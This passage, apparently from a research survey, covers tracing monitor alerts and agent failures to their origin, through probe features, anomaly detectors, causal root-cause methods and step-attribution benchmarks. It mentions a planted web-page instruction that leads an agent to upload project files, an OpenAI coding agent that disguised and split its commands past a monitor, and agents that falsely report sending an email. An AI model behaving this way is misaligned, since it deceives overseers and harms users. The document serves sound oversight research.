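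More recordings of the model's activity on ordinary prompts wouldn't necessarily help. There is a proof that two models can behave identically on every ordinary prompt and still respond differently when someone edits their activations in a direction that ordinary prompts never vary. We therefore can't determine the effect of such an edit from recorded activity alone.

These findings count against the common shortcut of treating a feature as the cause of an alert because it is usually active in runs that raise alerts. Such a feature may be a good candidate, but only removing it would show whether it raised the score or affected the agent's behaviour. The findings don't undermine the exact sum over features, which follows from the probe's own formula. They also don't apply directly to Concept-Targeted Attribution, which traces influence through the model's computation instead of using correlations.

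### Unusual activity in "quirky" models

There may be no examples of a new kind of failure to train a probe on. Mechanistic anomaly detection, like the distance detector, needs only examples of normal behaviour and flags internal activity that differs from what those examples produce.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea on models with two modes. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-type names, then had to separate the two modes on harder questions with new names.

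No detector worked across all models and tasks. On arithmetic, the average AUROC across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both Mistral and Llama. On judging the sentiment of a text, it was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, which is about chance, although the models had learned to behave differently in the two modes. Trying another detector often didn't help, because most detectors that used activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

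A detector could have a high AUROC without having found the faulty reasoning. Mistral never properly learned the two modes for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), yet the detectors still averaged an AUROC of 0.88 on that task. They may have been reacting to the names. In an earlier version of the test, where the names were always Alice and Bob, detection was easier on most tasks, which also suggests that the detectors could get the answer from the names. Identifying the responsible features might have revealed this.

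Johnston and colleagues tested detection but not localization. They reported results by layer, but a layer is too large to explain much. Two of their detectors could easily be adapted to identify individual features. One counts the autoencoder features that are active in a case but were never active in the normal data, so it could also list them. The other adds up squared deviations across features, so its score can be split exactly into each feature's contribution. Neither list would be very useful until someone tested whether it contained the right features. Naagarajan and Streif's distance detector does localize, but to a step in an agent's run rather than a feature.

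### What a feature's label tells a reviewer

A feature can show that a monitor is responding to something its developers didn't intend. Palit and colleagues wanted their toxicity probe to isolate harmful intent, so they trained it on pairs of sentences, one toxic and one rewritten without the toxicity, to keep it from relying on the topic. But two features in the first layer carried most of the signal they could identify, and both respond to particular words. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. A developer who knew this would expect false alarms on texts that merely quote abuse, such as the harassment report.

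Features were less informative for the other concepts. The presence or absence of 100 features explained at most 23 percent of the variation in the sentiment score across prompts, and only 8 percent at the layer the method had chosen. For reasoning, the maximum was 14 percent. Palit and colleagues suggest that sentiment in film reviews depends on things like metaphor and negation, which a list of active features doesn't capture. The list also left out how active each feature was, so an analysis that included this might explain more.

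The labels can be misleading. The feature labeled "expletives and slurs" also appeared in 87 of 100 film-review prompts and was about equally active on positive and negative ones. Palit and colleagues describe it there as marking the style of film reviews. A reviewer who saw the original label on an alert about a film review might search for swearing that isn't there. Palit and colleagues also describe another feature as a truth detector for news-style factual claims in one place and as a feature for city names in another.

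It would be safer to show the reviewer the passages where the feature was active, along with other texts that activate it, so the reviewer can judge whether the label fits this case. Comparing the flagged run with benign runs would also help, because a feature that is equally active in both can't by itself explain why this run was flagged.

Someone also has to decide how many features to show. Even after pruning, the toxicity graphs contained about 356 features on average, far too many to read for each alert. Showing only the top three would be practical, but the experiments removed whole groups of features together, so they didn't measure how much of the score any three account for. Measuring that would require a removal test for each alert.

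Few models have the tools for this kind of analysis. Cross-layer transcoders are expensive to train, and only a small number are publicly available. Palit and colleagues used models with one and two billion parameters. The operator of a larger model would probably have to train a transcoder first. An operator who can use a model only through a company's interface usually cannot see its activations and would have to rely on the text of the run.

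## How can an anomaly be traced back through a chain of causes?

Removing a passage or a feature can show what raised a monitor's score, but someone repairing a system needs to know where the fault began. Engineers who run large software services have the same problem. When a database slows down, every service that relies on it slows down too, so one fault can set off dozens of alerts. Engineers call the search for the original fault "root-cause analysis".

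The more formal methods start from a causal graph, a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the first is called a parent of the second. Each variable also has a mechanism, a formula that computes its value from its parents' values and a noise term, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. A root cause is then a variable whose value is surprising given its parents' values.

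Suppose X is the traffic to a website, Y is the delay in its database, and Z is the delay that customers see, each measured as a difference from its mean. Traffic affects the database, and the database affects the customers:

Y = 2X + noise

Z = Y + noise

X and both noise terms have a variance of 1, so Y has a variance of 5 and Z a variance of 6. One day the measurements are:

| Variable | Observed | Standard deviations from its mean | Expected given its parent | Difference from expected |
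|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (traffic) | 0.1 | 0.1 | (no parent) | 0.1 |
| Y (database delay) | 5.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Z (customers' delay) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.2 | −0.2 |

Taken alone, Y and Z look about equally unusual, so an engineer might investigate either one first. Given the values of their parents, Y is off by 5.0 standard deviations and Z by only 0.2. So the fault began in the database (Y), and the customers' delay (Z) is a symptom.

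### Dividing an anomaly among noise terms

Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, turn this rule into a measure of how much each variable contributed. They first put the anomaly on a common scale. For a variable such as Z, the information-theoretic outlier score is

*S*(*z*) = −log *P*(|Z| ≥ |*z*|)

This score is the negative logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9, whatever the units of the variable. The same conversion works for any existing anomaly score. In the example, Z would be at least this extreme 4.1 percent of the time, so it scores 3.2.

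The method next recovers the noise terms, which are 0.1, 5.0 and −0.2. It then replaces some of them with random draws from their normal distributions, keeps the others fixed, and calculates how often Z would still be at least as extreme as 5.0. This happens 46 percent of the time when only X's noise is randomized, 58 percent when only Z's is, and about six times in ten million when only Y's is, so the anomaly would almost certainly not have occurred if the database had behaved normally.

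The effect of randomizing one noise term depends on which others are already random, so the method averages the effect over every order in which the terms can be randomized. This average is a Shapley value. Y gets 7.3, X gets −3.0 and Z gets −1.1, which add up to the score of 3.2. X's share is negative because its actual value did little to make Z extreme, whereas random traffic would sometimes have made Z extreme by itself.

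The earlier Shapley splits divided a score among observed values, but this calculation divides it among noise terms, so a variable gets no credit for an abnormality it merely inherited. PyWhy's *Anomaly Attribution*, the documentation for a software version of the method, gives an example with a chain of four variables and a fault in the second. The second variable gets 7.41 and the first 0.60, while the two after the fault get almost exactly zero, although both are abnormal.

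Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random graphs with linear mechanisms, injecting faults into one to five noise terms at a time. It ranked the faulty variables better than a simple ranking by z-score did. When they deleted 10, 20 or 40 percent of the arrows before fitting the mechanisms, the method's accuracy fell but stayed at least as high as that of the simple ranking. They warn against generalizing from this result, since the fitted mechanisms still had the right linear form.

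They also applied it to river flows in England. They modelled the flow at a station below where three rivers meet as the sum of the three upstream flows plus any hidden inflow. The method attributed an extreme flow on 16 March 2019 almost entirely to peaks upstream. This is sensible, but the mechanism was known from physics, and few systems have one so simple.

### Objections and simpler methods

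Okati, Orchard and colleagues (2025) object in *Root cause analysis of outliers with missing structural knowledge* that the method needs both the graph and the mechanisms, which people seldom know. Budhathoki and colleagues accept this and say that causal attribution seems to require knowing the graph.

Another objection is that an anomaly forces the fitted models to make predictions where there are few data, and a more extreme fault makes them extrapolate further. Suppose the website in the example cuts off any wait at 3.0. Normal data would contain few such cases, so the fitted mechanism would probably still be close to Z = Y. With the database delay at 5.2, Z would be 3.0, about 2.2 standard deviations below the prediction, so the website would look anomalous even though it was working as designed.

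Shapley values are also costly. Budhathoki and colleagues report exact answers within minutes for up to tens of variables, but larger systems need approximations.

Okati and colleagues propose two methods that score each variable separately. Smooth Traversal uses the causal graph, but not the mechanisms, to look for the variable whose score rises most above its parents' scores. Score Ordering ranks the variables by score and needs neither the graph nor the mechanisms.

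In the example, X scores 0.1, Y scores 3.9 and Z scores 3.2, so both methods pick Y. If Z had been 5.8, only 0.6 more than expected, instead of 5.0, its score would have been 4.0. Score Ordering would then wrongly pick Z, while Smooth Traversal would still pick Y because Z's score would be only 0.1 above its parent's.

The justification for both is a theorem that a weak anomaly is unlikely to cause a much stronger one. Budhathoki and colleagues had already proved the basic inequality for two variables:

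*P*(*S*(Y) ≥ *c* + *δ*, given *S*(X) ≥ *c*) ≤ e^(−*δ*)

The theorem holds because an event that occurs in 1 run in 10,000 can follow one that occurs in 1 run in 100 at most 1 percent of the time. Otherwise, the rarer event would be more common than it is. In the traffic example, the gap between X and Y is 3.8, so traffic at least as unusual as that day's would come with a database delay this extreme at most about 2 percent of the time. The gap between Z and Y is only 0.7, which gives a limit of 49 percent. Traffic is therefore an unlikely cause, but the theorem gives little basis for choosing between the two delays.

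The scores must be calibrated as tail probabilities, and the inequality can be read causally only if no hidden factor affects both variables. Okati and colleagues extend this to whole graphs, assuming that there is a single root cause and that the graph is a polytree. A polytree has at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) avoids the polytree assumption but requires linear mechanisms. Its method compares each variable with a prediction from all the other variables, which needs only the correlations in normal data. In the example, X differs from its prediction by 4.4 standard deviations, Y by 3.7 and Z by 0.2. The gap for X is large because a delay of 5.2 would normally go with heavy traffic. The method then drops any variable that looks ordinary by itself, which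 removes X and leaves Y.

They prove that this works in general for a strong enough fault, as long as the other mechanisms stay the same. If the graph has loops, some parents of the root cause may remain on the list. On simulated data with 100 variables, the fastest version took 1.6 seconds on average, while an earlier method that searches orderings of the variables took more than three hours. On most of the real data, though, the fastest version did about as well as ranking variables by how abnormal they were.

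The graph can also be estimated from data. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis* (Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues, 2024) does this and adds a black-box model's prediction error to the graph as a variable. In the paper's test, a fault in one input spread to a second input, on which the predictions mostly depended. The paper's method identified the first input as the source. Five methods that don't account for causes, including LIME and likelihood compensation, almost never did, and most picked the second input instead. An operator could add a monitor's score to a graph in the same way and trace it back to the origin of the fault. But the method performed poorly when the abnormal noise was small relative to the usual noise.

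### SIREN

*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, January 2026) introduces SIREN, a method that keeps the graph and the noise terms but replaces the Shapley calculation. SIREN trains neural networks to estimate how the log-probability of the data changes with each noise term. It then follows many random paths from the anomaly back towards normal values and adds up each noise term's effect along the way. This avoids going through subsets of variables and doesn't need the training data when explaining an anomaly. SIREN also allows the amount of noise to depend on a variable's parents, as when deliveries become less predictable at busy times. The graph must still be known and include every common cause.

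They measured how well each method ranked the true root causes, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Method | Random graphs | Simulated online shop |
|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 |
| BIGEN (integrated gradients, linear model) | 75.7 | 89.4 |
| CIRCA (difference from the value expected given the parents) | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| Budhathoki and colleagues | 58.6 | 92.2 |
| Traversal of abnormal variables | 51.4 | 50.4 |
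| Ranking by z-score | 41.6 | 43.8 |

SIREN's advantage was large on random graphs with nonlinear mechanisms but disappeared in the online shop, where the mechanisms were linear. In a supply-chain test, SIREN scored 92.7 for its first choice and the Shapley method scored 77.0. The abstract describes the shop and supply-chain data as real-world, but both were simulated. Nguyen and colleagues say that the Shapley method requires linear mechanisms, but according to PyWhy's documentation, the method can handle nonlinear ones.

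SIREN's shares don't generally add up to the change in the anomaly score, although Nguyen and colleagues state that they do. The formula multiplies each variable's share by half of that variable's distance from normal. In their proof, they ignore this factor as if it were a constant, but it differs between variables. This doesn't undermine the measured rankings, but one shouldn't read the shares as parts of a total.

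### Failures of real software services

Public benchmarks test these ideas on microservice applications, which consist of many small programs that call one another. The best known include *RCAEval* by Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2024), with 735 failures from three applications, and PetShop, a simulated pet-adoption service. Their records contain measurements such as processor load and delays, and sometimes logs.

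Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran 16 methods on such benchmarks. Two of them correspond closely to the two ways of reading the traffic example. CIRCA ranks variables by how surprising they are given their parents, and a simple test rule picks the measurement with the largest z-score. These are the shares of failures in which each method's first choice was right:

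| System | Failures | CIRCA | Largest z-score | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique, first release | 125 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Sock Shop, first release | 125 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Train Ticket, first release | 125 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Online Boutique, second release | 90 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Sock Shop, second release | 90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Train Ticket, second release | 90 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
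| PetShop, high traffic | 26 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| PetShop, low traffic | 26 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

CIRCA did better on four of the eight and the z-score rule on the other four. The causal rule is right in theory, but it depends on a graph and on mechanisms fitted to limited data. On OpenRCA, another benchmark, CIRCA could not run because the step that learns the graph fails when there are more measurements than points in time. On the two PetShop scenarios, a counterfactual attribution method of the same type as Budhathoki and colleagues' got 31 and 15 percent, while a simple ranking by correlation that comes with the benchmark got 73 and 58 percent.

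Picking the most abnormal variable can also fail badly. BARO, a method of this kind, ranked the true cause first in 85 percent of the first set of Sock Shop failures but only 7 percent of the second. The second set added measurements of disk activity, and BARO ranked the database's disk first in 81 of 90 cases, regardless of the fault. The true cause was still among its top three choices 96 percent of the time, so a reviewer who considered all three would rarely have missed it.

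Language-model agents now do much of this work by writing code to search the records. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests whether they can identify the faulty component, the reason for a failure, its starting time, or some combination of these. At its release, it had 335 failures and 68 gigabytes of records, and the best agent solved 11.3 percent of the failures. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026), GPT-5.5 working in an ordinary coding agent scored between 23 and 57 percent on OpenRCA's three systems, and between 37 and 73 percent when given notes and tools built up from earlier failures. Both ranges cover only the most recent fifth of the cases, and the 73 percent is apparently 8 out of 11 cases.

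Results on ITBench, another benchmark, from IBM, are in a similar range. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its version in May with a top score of 47 percent. Its *ITBench-AA Benchmark* now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2 percent. Agents have to name the parts of the system responsible for a failure and lose points for naming extra ones. This scoring suits a reviewer who has to check every part named.

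An agent can give a correct answer without a complete investigation. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) also checks whether an agent collected the evidence needed to confirm its answer. In its tests, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting that evidence in 33 percent of cases on one application and 29 percent on another. *DataTrace* (2026) describes a similar finding from OpenRCA's successor.

Favouring the earliest anomaly as the likely cause is a common rule of thumb that made diagnosis less accurate on one system. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a five-step procedure that included this rule. It solved 11 of 78 cases with the rule and 19 without it. Removing the rule also reduced the typical error in the starting time from 700 seconds to 34. They suspect that the records often begin with the tail end of a previous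 fault, so the earliest anomaly belongs to a different failure. They ran the comparison only once and did not test it for significance.

Specific knowledge helped most. Failures in a sister system yielded rules about which measurements distinguish which faults, and these rules raised the number of cases solved from 11 to 28. Four algorithms that learn a causal graph from the data did worse than picking the largest anomaly.

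### What carries over to agent runs

An agent run is easier to trace than a software service in one respect, because the order of the steps determines the direction of every arrow. But an agent usually reads everything that came before, so each step has all the earlier ones as parents, and a 12-step run has 66 arrows. Such a graph rules out few possible causes. It is also far from a polytree, since step 3 can affect step 9 both directly and through the plan at step 5. Researchers have therefore tried to build sparser dependency graphs from the content of runs.

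The language model behind the agent is itself a mechanism. It assigns each token a probability given all the earlier text, so an operator with access to those probabilities could calculate how surprising each step was. Raw probabilities are a poor measure, though, because any particular wording of a long step is improbable, even when the step is ordinary.

Even a good measure of surprise may not find the step to correct. In the run with the planted instruction, the upload at step 9 is unsurprising given the plan at step 5. The plan may be unsurprising too, if this agent tends to obey instructions it reads. The surprising part is the web page at step 3, which came from outside. The rule would lead a reviewer to the planted text but would miss the decisive step, because a mistake that an agent makes reliably is not surprising for that agent.

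To find step 5 this way, an operator would need a model of how a well-behaved agent acts in the same situation, which operators seldom have. Naagarajan and Streif's distance detector compares each step with the average over successful runs, not with what one would expect given the preceding steps. Its scores are therefore more like the 2.3 and 2.0 in the traffic example than the 5.0 and 0.2. An operator who can rerun the agent may not need a fitted model, because replay tests a step's effect directly.

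The theorem about weak and strong anomalies offers little protection against attackers. A monitor's rating from 0 to 100 isn't a tail probability, so a planted sentence may get a low rating and still cause an upload with a very high one. Calibrating the ratings wouldn't fully solve this, because the theorem describes an average over anomalies that arise at their natural rates, but an attacker can search for the rare text that looks ordinary and has a large effect.

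Hidden common causes also make tracing harder. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) shows that when they are present, several sets of root causes can fit the same data equally well. The OpenAI coding agent that disguised its commands is probably an example, because the wording of the developer prompt caused the problem and influenced every step. If the record given to a localization method leaves out that prompt, the method can only attribute the anomaly to the steps.

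There also isn't always an agreed answer to test a method against. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators with the complete record of long agent runs independently marked the root step in each. They chose the same step in 40 percent of cases, and half of the time their choices were at least five steps apart.

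## How well can a model name the responsible step by reading the run?

A language model can also read the record of a failed run and name the step where it went wrong. This doesn't require a causal graph, activations or reruns, so an operator can try it on any logged run. The method is meant to find where the failure began, which may not be what raised a monitor's score.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this task called Who&When. It has 184 failed runs in which several agents took turns working on a question. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled the team of agents for that question, and these runs average 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average 29 steps.

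The model has to name the decisive step. Three experts produced the labels by reading the runs and imagining what correcting each mistake would have changed, without replaying anything.

The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels, and the three settled those by discussion.

### Three ways to read a run

The simplest procedure is to have the model read the whole run at once and name the responsible step. This takes a single call, but the model has to consider all the steps together.

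The model can instead receive the run one step at a time and label each step as sound or mistaken. The search ends at the first step labeled mistaken, so one false alarm before the decisive step makes the answer wrong. If the model mislabels 10 percent of sound steps, it will stop too early 34 percent of the time when the decisive step is the fifth, and 92 percent of the time when it is the 25th.

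In the last procedure, the model reads the whole run and decides whether the mistake is in the first or the second half, then reads only that half and chooses again, until one step remains. A 12-step run takes three or four choices, and the model cannot undo a wrong one. In the run with the planted instruction, the upload at step 9 is the most visible problem, and a model that chose the second half because of it could no longer name the plan at step 5.

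In 2025, the best accuracy at naming the responsible step was about 25 percent on the short runs and 9 percent on the long ones. Naming the responsible agent was easier, with a best accuracy of 53.5 percent, partly because a run has far fewer agents than steps.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for several. Claude Opus 5 named the labelled step in 51 percent of short runs and 36 percent of long ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 52 and 36 percent. The older Claude Opus 4.8 got 46 and 39 percent.

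These differences between models mean little because the test was small. The percentages imply that it used only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 got just one more long run right than Opus 5. A model that got 10 of the 28 long runs right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 21 to 54 percent. The improvement since 2025 is too large to be noise, though some of it could come from models having seen the public labels during training.

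### Locating the step from a model's activations

Zheng and colleagues also tested seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Even with the best of three prompting methods for each, the models named the labelled step in only 11 to 24 percent of short runs and 4 to 18 percent of long ones.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the same models' activations. For each step in a run, a probe reads the activations at the step's last token and scores how likely that step is to be the labelled one. The step with the highest score is the prediction. The probes were right in 37 to 48 percent of short runs and 18 to 29 percent of long ones. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, accuracy on short runs rose from 14 percent with prompting to 48 percent with a probe, close to the 51 percent that Opus 5 got with prompting.

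Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but the comparison favours the probes, because only they were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark. A probe may have learned to use cues such as a step's position or the acting agent, both of which activations encode, to predict which steps annotators tend to label. Position alone can be a strong clue, since always naming the last step scores well on some benchmarks. A classifier given only position and agent would have been a useful control.

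The researchers also trained probes at two places in every layer, but they don't explain how they chose which probe to use for each reported figure. If they picked the one that did best on the test runs, the figures are too high.

Their intervention, called grafting, tries to bring the information into the model's answer. It works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens:

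1. On the training runs, find "locator" heads, which pay most attention to the labelled step just before the model answers.
2. Find "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number that the model gives.
3. On a new run, let up to five locator heads vote for the step they attend to most.
4. Add a signal to the writer heads that makes the winning step's number more likely as the answer.

If most locator heads attended to step 5 while the model was about to answer 9, the signal would push the answer towards 5. Finding the locator heads requires labelled runs, but grafting can then be used on a new run without knowing its correct answer.

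It improved on the best prompting method for all seven models on both sets, reaching 22 to 38 percent on short runs and 11 to 29 percent on long ones. (These figures come from the paper's results table; some figures in its text differ.) The improvement may come entirely from the vote. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the winning step was correct by itself, so it is unclear why an operator would pass that step through the model instead of using it directly.

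### Checking rules at each step

Another approach is to give the model a list of the rules that the agent broke along with the record of the run, as *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does. Each rule has a guard, which determines whether the rule applies to a step, and an assertion, which the step either satisfies or violates. In one retail task, an agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. The check for one rule counted the options in the tool's response and found a different number.

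A language model writes some rules before the run, from the tool descriptions and any written policy, and others during the run, from the steps so far. Code checks the rules that concern structured data, and a language model checks the rest. Every violation goes into a log with its step and the evidence. A judge model then reads the run and the log, which it can overrule, and names the first failure from which the agent never recovered.

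Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs with GPT-5. These are the step accuracies in percent:

| Runs | Median length in steps | Judge without the log | Judge with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail tasks | 36 | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| Incidents in cloud services | 3 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6 | 34.1 |
| Mixed runs from two earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9 | 61.5 |

The average improvement of 75 percent reported in the abstract is over an adapted Who&When prompt, but the gain over the same judge without the log was 1.5 to 13 points. It was largest on the retail tasks, which came with a written policy that probably made good rules easier to write. The cheaper version of the system, which writes all the rules at once, cost 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

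The step that breaks a rule may come after the step where the fault began. In one Magentic-One run, an agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't. The clearest violation came at step 51, when a content filter blocked the agent, and the system identified the filter as the cause. The same could happen in the run with the planted instruction. A rule against sending project files to unknown addresses would flag the upload at step 9. Only a rule about plans, such as one requiring every planned action to serve the user's request, would flag step 5.

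The two benchmarks can also have different correct answers for the same run. In one Who&When run, the annotators marked an error that the agent later got around by switching to another tool. Barke and colleagues marked a later step, where the agent invented a file path and never recovered. A method that names either step will be counted wrong on one of the benchmarks.

### Separating an origin from the steps that inherit it

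After an agent makes a mistake, its later steps can look wrong even when they are reasonable responses to a false belief. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to filter out these steps by labelling the links between suspicious steps. The labels show whether a later step builds on an earlier one, introduces a new error, corrects an earlier error, repeats earlier work or is unrelated to the earlier step. They also show whether an earlier step was a dead end whose result was never used.

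In the 12-step run, the upload at step 9 builds on the plan at step 5, so the method would trace the blame back to step 5. The plan departs from the user's request, so step 5 remains a candidate. If the agent had dropped that plan at step 6, that would count as a correction and step 5 would no longer be a candidate.

To decide which steps are suspicious, the model first describes how the task should have gone. It is given the task, the tools, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, because the steps after an early mistake can all be consistent with it. After the filtering, the model takes the three strongest candidates and considers whether correcting each one would have led to the right answer. This experiment is again imagined, so its result is only as reliable as the model's judgment.

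The best step accuracy was 46 percent on the short Who&When runs and 29 percent on the long ones, using a different model for each. In a test with GPT-5.4-Mini, leaving out the link labels lowered accuracy from 42 to 37 percent on the short runs and from 22 to 19 percent on the long ones. Leaving out the summaries of the run at different levels of detail lowered accuracy more, so the links are only part of why the method works. On the long runs, the best setup came within five steps of the labelled step 53 percent of the time. A reviewer who checked five steps on either side of its answer would read up to 11 steps and still miss the labelled one nearly half the time.

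*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and maps the whole run. A model links each step to the later steps that use its results or instructions, then picks out suspicious steps and traces how errors spread from them. In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The ranking from step 12 had the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, but the comparison at step 16 left it out. The links from step 12 to 16 to 19 show that the agents had the right information until step 16, which is also the labelled step.

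Deng and colleagues compared the methods using the same model, GLM-5.2. They also used Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers insert the errors themselves. The figures are percentages of runs:

| Method | Who&When: exact step | Within one step | Within three steps | Who&When Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 17.9 | 46.7 | 68.5 | 69.7 |
| Step by step | 27.2 | 41.3 | 60.9 | 69.0 |
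| Halving | 31.5 | 44.6 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| AgentRx | 38.6 | 51.6 | 67.9 | 68.0 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 57.1 | 71.7 | 80.3 |

The "within three steps" column gives little information compared with the others, because two thirds of the Who&When runs are short. If mistakes were equally likely at every step of a 9-step run, a random guess would land within three steps of the labelled one 63 percent of the time. When the model read the whole run at once, its answer was often off by exactly one step, perhaps because it miscounted the steps or because it judged an adjacent step responsible.

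The links showing how errors spread seem to help the final judge. When Deng and colleagues removed only those links and kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell from 52.7 to 40.2 percent. But the candidates included the labelled step in 83 percent of runs, so even with the links, the judge passed over it in about 30 percent of all runs.

Using a stronger model may help about as much as adding structure. On the runs that Zheng and colleagues used, Opus 5 with a simple prompt was right about 46 percent of the time overall, not far below DeFA's 53 percent with GLM-5.2, though the two tests didn't use exactly the same runs. Long runs remain hard, with DeFA's accuracy falling from 46 percent on runs of 11 to 32 steps to 17 percent on runs of 33 to 130.

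The same model, reading the whole run at once, scored 18 percent on the original Who&When and 70 percent on Who&When Pro, which suggests that bad reading isn't the only reason for the low scores on the original. The inserted errors in Who&When Pro may be more obvious, but the correct answer is also less open to dispute, and for some runs the benchmark accepts more than one. Some of the "wrong" answers on the original are probably defensible readings of the run.

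### Judging every step separately

An operator who wants to fix everything that went wrong needs more than the decisive step. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark every error in 148 runs. About four in five of the runs involve research questions from the GAIA benchmark, and the rest involve software bugs from SWE-bench. The annotators found 841 errors, such as invented facts, badly formatted tool calls and needless repetition. When models had to name the step and type of each error, the best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for only 11 percent of the errors.

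In May 2026, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, reported a far better result from judging each step in a separate call. GPT-5.4 rates a model's output on things like reasoning and instruction following, and a tool call on whether it did what it was meant to do. A low rating flags the step. Other checks look at the whole run for problems such as repeated calls. Here is how GPT-5.4 did with each approach:

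| Measure | GAIA: whole run in one call | GAIA: separate steps | SWE-bench: whole run in one call | SWE-bench: separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization accuracy | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Finding the types of error (F1) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells tools of this kind. Their localization measure is generous because it is the share of flagged steps that annotators had also marked, so it ignores errors the method missed. A method that flagged one of ten faulty steps and nothing else would score 1. F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found, does penalise misses, and it improved much less.

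Flagging steps at random would also score fairly high, about 0.29 overall, because 575 of the 1,987 steps in TRAIL contain an error. That is what GPT-5.4 scored on GAIA when it read whole runs. Its 0.07 on SWE-bench is so far below chance that the model must have been doing something other than guessing. It had to copy a 16-character identifier for each faulty step out of a very long record, and it may often have given the wrong one. When software sends the steps one at a time, it already has the identifier for each step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from getting the identifiers right rather than from better diagnosis, though this is still useful to an operator. Separate calls also allowed every run to be examined, while 6 percent of the GAIA runs and 23 percent of the SWE-bench runs were too long for GPT-5.4 to read whole.

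Judging steps separately can miss faults that only appear across steps. Madvil and colleagues describe a run with four labelled problems. Step-level checks found a badly formatted tool call and an invented answer, but only whole-run checks found a poor search and a string of useless repeated calls. Step-level checks could miss the split-up payload of OpenAI's coding agent in the same way.

Inconsistent labels limit how well any method can score here. In one TRAIL run, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators marked the tool call as the error at steps 4 and 5, but at steps 6 and 7 they marked the model output that had produced the call. A method that always chose the same one would be scored wrong on two of the four steps.

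### Locating unsafe conduct

Most of these benchmarks cover agents that got a task wrong, but oversight often concerns agents that did something unsafe. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests unsafe behavior with 596 runs that average 24 steps. Nobody attacks the agent, but in 430 of the runs it does something risky by itself, such as transferring money without confirming the account or reporting that an email was sent when the tool had returned an error. Most of the runs are synthetic. The researchers generated safe runs, then made some of them risky by rewriting one to three steps.

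The main results cover the 536 synthetic runs. Scores are F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Telling risky runs from safe ones | 80 | 91 |
| Locating the risky steps | 59 | 90 |
| Locating them and naming one of 5 types of risk | 46 | 82 |
| Locating them and naming one of 12 subtypes | 36 | 73 |

The model is much worse at locating a risk than at noticing one, but the lowest scores also reflect the difficulty of naming the type of risk. The scoring for location is also lenient, because an answer counts if it is within three steps of the right one. In a 24-step run, a random step would be that close to any given risky step about 27 percent of the time. The human scores may somewhat overstate human ability, since the people tested had trained with the annotators and the benchmark kept only runs that all three annotators had accepted.

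According to the abstract, the best model scores below 37 on the hardest task. That matches the main results, where Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 36.7, but the same model scored 37.9 with extended reasoning turned off in a separate test of reasoning settings. More reasoning didn't reliably improve scores on any of the tasks.

Wang and colleagues also cut off the risky runs right after the first risky action, to simulate live monitoring. Sonnet 4.6's detection score fell from 80 to 64. This test had a different mix of safe and risky runs, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the drop suggests that the model often relies on later consequences, which an operator who wants to stop an agent in time can't wait for.

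### How annotators tell onset from symptom

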